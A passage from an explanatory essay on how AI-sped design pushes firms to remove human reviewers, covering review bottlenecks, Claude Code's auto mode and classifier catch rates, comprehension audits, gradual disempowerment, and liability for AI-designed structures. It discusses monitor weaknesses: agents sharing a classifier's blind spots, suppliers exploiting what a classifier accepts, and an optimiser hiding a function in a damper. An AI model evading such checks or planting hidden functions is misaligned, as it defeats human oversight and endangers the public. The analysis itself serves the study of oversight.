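times as fast. Suppose the footbridge takes 20 months, with 40% of the time spent on design and 60% on implementation. The last column of the table shows how many such bridges a contractor could complete in five years, working on one at a time.

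| Change | Months per bridge | Speed compared with the start | Bridges in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Implementation takes half as long | 14 | 1.43 | 4.3 |
| Design is instant | 12 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 3.33 | 10 |

If a project takes eight months to design and 12 months to implement, halving implementation time cuts the total from 20 months to 14, making the project 1.43 times as fast. Once AI makes design instant, the same improvement cuts the total from 12 months to six, making the project twice as fast. Better design AI therefore increases the reward for removing people from the remaining steps.

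The reward for faster implementation, however, differs between customers and contractors. Halving implementation time saves six months for a town that wants a single bridge, whether or not design is instant, so instant design gives the town no new reason to hurry. For a contractor, the same halving yields about 1.3 extra bridges in five years before design becomes instant, and five extra afterward. The pressure to remove people from implementation should therefore be stronger among firms that sell speed than among their occasional customers.

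By the same arithmetic, a single safeguard such as a three-week independent check takes up about 3% of a 20-month project but nearly 12% of a six-month one. The checker therefore looks like a bottleneck in the shorter project, even though she works as fast as before. An agent cannot make concrete set faster, so it can halve implementation time only if paperwork and waiting account for at least half of it.

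In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect a similar pattern across the economy. They argue that tasks which still require people could become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a design that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost about $1 in five years, while three weeks of an engineer's time would probably cost as much as it does now. They caution that more advanced systems may need far more computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

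### Keeping intelligence separate from action

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) questions how closely intelligence and agency are linked. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and he suggests that a person or an AI agent can similarly borrow intelligence from a model that has no goals. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing power behind a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would have gone into the text predictor, and the rest into making it act. Training on that scale takes trillions of small adjustments, too many for a system that has to act and wait for a result each time.

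That estimate dates from 2023, and developers have since used much more computing power to train models through trial and error. Even if it still held, it wouldn't keep humans as implementers. Barak explicitly does not claim that tools alone would match the economic benefits of agents. A commenter on his post replied that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do so. Barak had not denied this. He argued that if many agents draw on the same underlying model, a world of competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single AI, though he adds that such a world might not be safer.

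Bengio's Scientist AI also separates predicting from acting. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, ordinary program code, which they call a scaffold, queries the predictor and may use the answers to choose actions. Before each action, the scaffold gets the predictor's estimate of how much the action would raise the chance of specified harms, and blocks the action if the increase exceeds a set limit.

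They measure the increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Suppose the chance of a serious accident is one in 1,000 if the scaffold does nothing and one in 500 if it orders a cheaper grade of steel. Ordering the steel would raise the log-odds by about 0.69, so the scaffold would place the order under a limit of 1 but not under a limit of 0.5.

This arrangement does not need a human implementer. People write and audit the scaffold and set the limit, but the scaffold can order the steel itself. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety guarantees do not rule out using the predictor in an agentic system. A blocked action can trigger a safe fallback, and a town could make that fallback a call to its structural engineer. She would then see only the actions the predictor had flagged as dangerous, so she would be unlikely to catch a danger it had missed.

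### Agents in purchasing, permitting and business

AI is taking over parts of implementation at very different speeds, and it started early in purchasing. In a 2021 pilot, Walmart's Canadian business had a chatbot from the software company Pactum negotiate with 89 suppliers. The chatbot reached agreements with 64% of them and saved 1.5% on average. Walmart's staff had decided in advance which terms it could trade. Many small suppliers had previously received standard terms because buyers had no time to negotiate with them, so the chatbot seems to have mostly added new negotiations rather than replaced human negotiators.

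Larger purchases are harder for an agent. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) considers a car manufacturer whose agent is looking for a parts supplier. The agent needs to know what the rest of the company is trying to do, but some of the people who could tell it may mislead it because their careers depend on its choice. If it negotiates a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than anybody can follow, someone has to sign it, and Bryan, an economist, asks whether that person should be liable for a document they cannot fully read. These are arguments rather than data, but they suggest that an agent able to buy the footbridge's bolts might still be far from able to manage the bridge's main contract.

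In permitting, software mostly helps people prepare and search documents. PermitAI, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed for the US Department of Energy, helps officials search past environmental reviews and organise public comments. In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI tools to draft the engineering and safety reports for nuclear licence applications. People check the drafts, and the regulator still decides whether to grant a licence.

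Such tools could save months without taking any decisions away from people. But if an applicant drafts a safety report with one AI model and the official relies on a similar model to summarise it, both people could miss the same problems.

Companies have also tried letting an agent run an entire business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and set prices, while people restocked the shelves. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to customers who asked. Luna's later shop in San Francisco also depended on help from Andon Labs' staff.

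These trials reverse the design-only arrangement, because the AI makes the decisions and people do the physical work. The companies that ran them were testing what agents could do and were willing to lose some money, so the trials provide little evidence about what a firm would risk under competition.

### When output grows faster than review

Software development offers the best data on what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a longer process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The first tools completed lines as programmers typed, later ones edited code alongside them, and the newest carry out tasks on their own.

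Adopting all three raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and finished releases by only 30%. The gap was especially wide for agents that work alongside a developer, which increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, a value of 0.25 gives the formula

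Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is the output of a stage, X is the code that reaches it and H is the human effort there. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Even an unlimited amount of code would then raise Y only to about 1.26, unless people also put in more effort. (The equal weights are for illustration.)

More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or people need time to find them. Their data cover public projects and developers who chose to adopt the tools, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

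A company can respond to such a bottleneck by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. The company came close to the target by April 2026. The volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

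| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

People were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before. But the total had risen 3.1-fold and the share that nobody reviewed had grown from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. This is close to what Amdahl's law predicts, with faster writing followed by pressure on reviewers.

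The company saw no sudden fall in quality, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. It would also miss a hidden function, because developers have little reason to reverse a change that seems to work. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may move more slowly.

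### From approving every step to approving none

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent originally asked permission before changing any file or running any command. This default was safe, but it meant users couldn't start a large task and leave it running. In auto mode, Claude makes these permission decisions itself, while other safeguards check its actions before they run.

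In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several types of customer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though the heaviest users may have been the first to switch it on.

A 97% approval rate could simply mean that nearly all requests were harmless, so tests with dangerous commands are more informative. According to the software vendor Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic sells the product, so an independent test would be useful.

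These figures help explain how a sensible organisation could end up with nobody checking. Suppose an agent orders parts for the town, 1,000 of its orders over several years are harmful, and the same detection rates apply. Suppose also that a purchasing manager recognises 80% of the harmful orders they read carefully, but has time to read only one order in ten.

| Arrangement | Harmful orders stopped out of 1,000 |
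|---|---|
| The manager approves every order while still alert | 170 |
| The manager approves every order after many requests | 50 |
| The manager reads one order in ten carefully | 80 |
| Software checks every order | 890 |
| Software checks every order, and the manager reads one in ten | 899 |

Carefully reading a sample of orders is better than tiredly approving all of them, and adding software is a much larger improvement. Once the software is in place, the manager stops only nine more harmful orders out of 1,000, and a finance director looking for savings could reasonably ask whether she is worth her salary. Each change, including removing her, looks justified, but the last one leaves no person reading the orders.

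The calculation assumes that the software and the manager miss harmful orders independently, and that nobody tries to exploit the software's weaknesses. An agent built on the same model as the classifier might share its blind spots. A malicious supplier could learn what the classifier accepts and use that knowledge on every order. In both cases, the manager's sample would be worth more than the table suggests.

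People can give fewer approvals and still pay attention. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous. Still, this difference is a reason to ask people for a few important decisions instead of hundreds of small ones. Approving a bridge design is more like approving a plan, so a design-only system may make better use of people's attention than an agent that keeps asking permission.

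Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined millions of interactions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. The longest sessions without supervision now exceed 40 minutes. Interrupting works well for code because a programmer can usually undo a change. It is less useful after an agent has done something hard to reverse, such as ordering 20 tonnes of made-to-measure steel.

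Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe the same loss of attention inside AI companies. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". They also point out that Anthropic's definition of an AI-led task requires a person to supervise and approve the work, but not to understand it.

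Their remedy is a stricter form of sampling. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behavior without help from AI. The team would not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, which nobody fully understands. If the team failed, development that depended on that work would stop until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything.

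Sampling is good at detecting common problems. If a team doesn't understand 30% of its work, ten random audits have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure. But if one of 1,000 pieces of work contains a hidden function, ten audits have a 1% chance of even selecting it. Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to stop a general decline in understanding, and their proposal is better suited to that than to finding one bad design.

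This erosion could extend well beyond a single company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out instructions. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and competition penalises those that hold back from using AI. On this view, the permit officer's objection to the footbridge has force because the town cannot proceed without her, and if software could grant the permit, the town could ignore her objection.

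The argument is a forecast, and data on pull requests can't confirm it. Voters and owners might also use AI to supervise institutions more closely than they can now. But the software company is a small example of the mechanism. It set a target for output, and the amount of unreviewed work grew without anyone having to decide that human review was unimportant.

### What could slow the transfer

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. These obstacles differ greatly from one step to another.

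Legal duties are strongest where a law names the person who must act. A Bavarian checking engineer or the qualified person who releases a batch of medicine cannot hand the job to software unless the law changes, however much faster the software is. Purchasing has little such protection. Many American states have adopted a 1999 model law that recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed the terms. The town's agent could therefore legally buy steel long before it could legally certify that the bridge will stand.

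A requirement to keep a person in the chain may also produce only approval without real review, since a tired reviewer who approves nearly everything might satisfy a badly written rule. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

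Liability for an agent's mistakes makes companies cautious, and insurance can strengthen or weaken that caution. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A contractor without cover for its agent's orders has a good reason to keep a purchasing manager. If insurers later sell affordable cover for agents, or find that agents cause fewer claims than people do, that reason disappears. Insurers could also cover only contractors who keep an independent check, but they have little reason to insist on one that doesn't reduce claims.

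Customers and business partners can also resist the change. Bryan thinks getting suppliers, customers and regulators to accept an agent is harder than making it capable. He compares agents with tractors, which brought their main benefits only once farms had suitable ploughs, larger fields, grain silos and trained mechanics. But he sees these obstacles as a problem to solve, and urges companies and governments to change their procedures so that agents can do more. According to Hyrax, Anthropic left auto mode off by default for its Enterprise customers, so those organisations had to choose to turn it on.

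A firm has difficulty holding back when its competitors do not. Suppose two contractors each win half of a region's bridge orders, and one of them drops its voluntary independent checks, finishes sooner and wins 60%. If the other then does the same, each is back to half the orders, but neither has its bridges independently checked. As with DNA screening, a rule that binds every competitor would remove this problem, but such a rule is easier to enforce for bridges than for software or chemicals that come from abroad.

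Reversing the transfer also gets harder with time, because people lose skills they do not use. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors. A town whose agent has handled every purchase for ten years may have nobody left who knows which supplier delivers late. When Texas suspended its automated permit filing in 2026 and went back to paper, it still had staff who could review the applications.

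## Who answers when people carry out an AI's plan

A purchasing manager who approves a bad order can lose her job, and a structural engineer who approves a bad joint can lose her licence. An optimiser or an AI agent has no job or licence to lose. So when a town moves a task from a person to software, it also changes who has something to lose if the task goes wrong.

### Why responsibility makes people check

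In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor a simulated flight with an imperfect automated aid. Participants showed less automation bias if they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

A simple model shows what this effect depends on. A reviewer who considers only her own interests will check a design if

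p × d × a × L > c

where p is the chance that the design is flawed, d the chance that her check finds the flaw, a the chance that she has to answer for a flaw she missed, L what that would cost her, and c the cost of checking. Suppose that one design in ten is flawed, she would find 80% of flaws, she would answer for half of those she missed, and each would cost her $500,000. Checking is then worth $20,000 to her, so she will do it if it costs $12,000.

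If she cannot read the damper's control software and would find only 5% of its flaws, checking is worth $1,250. The penalty would have to rise to $4.8 million before she would check, and she would still miss 95% of the flaws. If she can find the flaws but there is only a 5% chance that she will have to answer for them, checking is worth $2,000. Good engineers also check because they don't want anyone to get hurt, but to do that they need time and a design they can analyse.

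### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", although it also found systemic problems. Managers had known for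 weeks that there was trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but they had kept the reactor running.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the pilots had raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles because the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and it came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

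Elish doesn't argue that these people made no mistakes. The Air France pilots had enough time to recover, and the standard remedy was simple. Blame also doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused mainly on the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced them to software. Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the nearest person, but a few famous accidents aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

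In the footbridge case, the nearest person might be the technician who loaded a file onto the damper's controller or the inspector on duty when the deck began to sway.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

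The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the operator could have switched off the automated system at any moment by braking or steering. She had a clear view of Herzberg for at least the last 5.6 seconds, and would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe if she had been watching. But she was looking down at her phone and turned back to the road about a second before impact.

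She had no control over the software. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded its record of her movements, so it never correctly predicted her path. When it recognised an emergency, it was designed to delay braking for one second without alerting the driver. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

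Uber's managers had made a lapse in attention more likely to be fatal. In autumn 2017 they replaced two-person crews with a single operator. They had caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rule in less than a year, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

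In March 2019, a county prosecutor decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). The prosecutor's office did not explain its reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Vasquez, the backup driver, was charged with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while a television show played on another phone, and that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

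Vasquez fits Elish's concept only in part, because she was much more able to prevent the death than the operators at Three Mile Island were to understand their reactor. But Uber's engineers could have prevented it too. When they later simulated the crash with revised software, the car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber ran this test itself, but if the result is right, changing the software would have protected people from every car in the fleet, not just the one Vasquez could have stopped.

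A design-only system gives its reviewers a better chance of catching a mistake than Vasquez had. A structural engineer can spend three weeks on a drawing and doesn't have to stay alert through hours when nothing happens. If the town gives her two days to review 100 drawings, she loses most of that advantage but still has to sign them.

### When nobody can fairly take the blame

Sometimes there is nobody to blame for what a machine does, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap in 2004. People usually deserve blame only for what they could know about and control, and a machine that learns may behave in ways nobody could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

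A gap in responsibility can also arise without any machine. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. Each of the eight people who could have stopped the footbridge might reasonably say that someone else was supposed to check the damper.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias identified only one of several gaps. The table applies their four kinds of responsibility to the footbridge.

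| Kind of responsibility | Question after the deck sways | How AI can leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Did anyone do wrong without a good excuse? | Nobody could have foreseen the flaw |
| Moral accountability | Can the project engineer explain why she chose this design? | She cannot follow how it works |
| Public accountability | Can the town's officials justify the decision to residents? | A private software company made the important choices |
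| Active responsibility | Did the people involved try to prevent harm beforehand? | They didn't see it as their job, or lacked the skill |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave legal liability off their list of four kinds of responsibility because it can exist independently of all of them. For example, a court may order a company to compensate someone even if nobody was to blame. They warn against treating liability as a full solution. A rich company may simply pay the compensation, and it usually pays nothing for reckless work that happens to hurt nobody.

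The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think the gap is less serious, and use bridges as an example. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if the risk is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable precautions for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone. Design codes help settle this for familiar bridges, but they help less with an optimiser's unfamiliar design.

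People can also be responsible for an earlier decision. A manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road can deserve blame even if she could not have predicted the particular crash. Similarly, a project engineer who accepts a damper that nobody can explain is responsible for taking that risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing organisations so that, for every important action, at least one person understands the system's abilities and limits and knows that she may have to answer for that action.

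Gaps and crumple zones can reinforce each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's point that when nobody is clearly to blame, people may look harder for a scapegoat.

### A name on the drawing

Engineering already has a way to prevent such gaps. In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal the plans for most public structures, and may seal only work done under her "responsible charge", which broadly means her direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that she must take part from the start and make or direct the engineering decisions, and that only reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

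An engineer who seals a design risks their career. After the Hyatt Regency walkways collapsed, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers, including the engineer of record, although the fabricator had proposed the fatal change. The engineers held responsible also had control, since they could have recalculated the connection.

Engineering bodies have so far applied the old rule to AI. In 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy that AI cannot be accountable for engineering work or replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The same year, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI-assisted software to draw up plans, gave them a high-level review and sealed them. The client then found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that using the software was not unethical in itself,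 but that the engineer had misused it and not been in responsible charge.

If a design-only system delivers a complete bridge design, an engineer who first sees it at that point cannot properly seal it, however good her review. She would have to help write the brief, choose the loads and decide between the candidate designs. But an engineer that closely involved can no longer check the design independently, so the town needs a second engineer to do that.

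Medicine puts a doctor between the designer and the user. Under the "learned intermediary" rule in most American states, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides whether the drug suits the patient. If regulators approve rentosertib, a doctor could refuse it to a patient with liver disease. She could not discover a rare side effect that the trials had missed, and the rule doesn't require her to. The manufacturer remains responsible for failing to warn her of risks it knew or should have known about. The rule works reasonably well because it gives both the doctor and the manufacturer duties they can carry out.

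### Liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if they took every care to prevent defects. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim.

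The directive also covers "digital manufacturing files", which contain the information a machine such as a lathe or a 3D printer needs to make an object automatically, but information alone does not count as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

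If a design-only optimiser sends a file straight to a cutting machine, the file is probably a product and its supplier may be liable for a defect in it. If the optimiser produces a drawing for an engineer to read, its developer can argue that the drawing is only information, not a product. A victim could answer that the optimiser itself is defective software. Until courts decide, keeping a person between the optimiser and the machine may shift some of the legal risk from the developer to that person.

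The EU's AI Act aims at prevention by requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible, which includes helping overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to override or stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This directly addresses the crumple zone by giving the responsible person power as well as a duty. But a 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the law lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The listed uses include safety components used to run road traffic and power supplies, but not structural design, so the requirements would probably not apply to the footbridge optimiser at all.

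### Liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. An appeals court ruled in 1991 that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not strictly liable to two readers who ate poisonous mushrooms. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Bridge drawings arguably resemble a chart more than a book.

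In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, treating the app's design as a product. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took proper care or that someone else was at fault.

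Civil courts can also divide responsibility, which the criminal case in Tempe did not do. In August 2025, a Florida jury found a Tesla driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for his dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Who pays for a flawed part

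Suppose a flaw in the footbridge injures a walker in an EU country. Because the bridge is fixed to the ground, it is not a product under the directive, but a bracket or damper built into it is.

| Flaw | Who would probably have to pay | Could they have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drawing makes a bracket too thin | The bracket's manufacturer, and the structural engineer if she was careless | The engineer could have recalculated it, but the manufacturer may not have known the load |
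| The brief omits the sideways push of people walking | The town or the engineer, if either should have noticed | Yes, by questioning the brief |
| The damper's original software, written by the optimiser, makes the deck sway | The damper's manufacturer, if it supplied the software | Only by testing the software with a realistic deck |
| A faulty update makes the deck sway a month after opening | The damper's manufacturer, if it controls updates | Yes, by testing the update before release |

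The bracket's manufacturer is in the worst position. It made exactly what the drawing showed, yet it may have to compensate the walker and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The directive protects a component maker that followed instructions from the manufacturer of a larger product, but it is unclear whether this protection applies when the larger object is a bridge.

The optimiser's developer may have had the most power to prevent the flaw, since it could have tested thousands of designs and corrected the same mistake for every customer. But the walker has to show that the optimiser was defective, not just that one of its designs was. The town cannot use the directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim under it. It would have to rely on its contract with the developer, and software companies commonly limit what they owe business customers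 to about a year's fees. If the town pays $20,000 a year and a failed bridge costs $3 million, the developer would owe less than 1% of the loss under such a limit. The town could negotiate a higher limit or require the developer to carry insurance.

Liability gives the least protection against deliberate harm. A corrupt official who expects to be abroad when the bridge fails has little reason to fear a lawsuit. If the optimiser hid a function in the damper, the engineer and the developer may both have an honest excuse for missing it. The damper's manufacturer might still compensate the walker, though it did not know about the function. A firm worth $10 million can also lose at most $10 million, whether its design does $10 million of damage or $10 billion.
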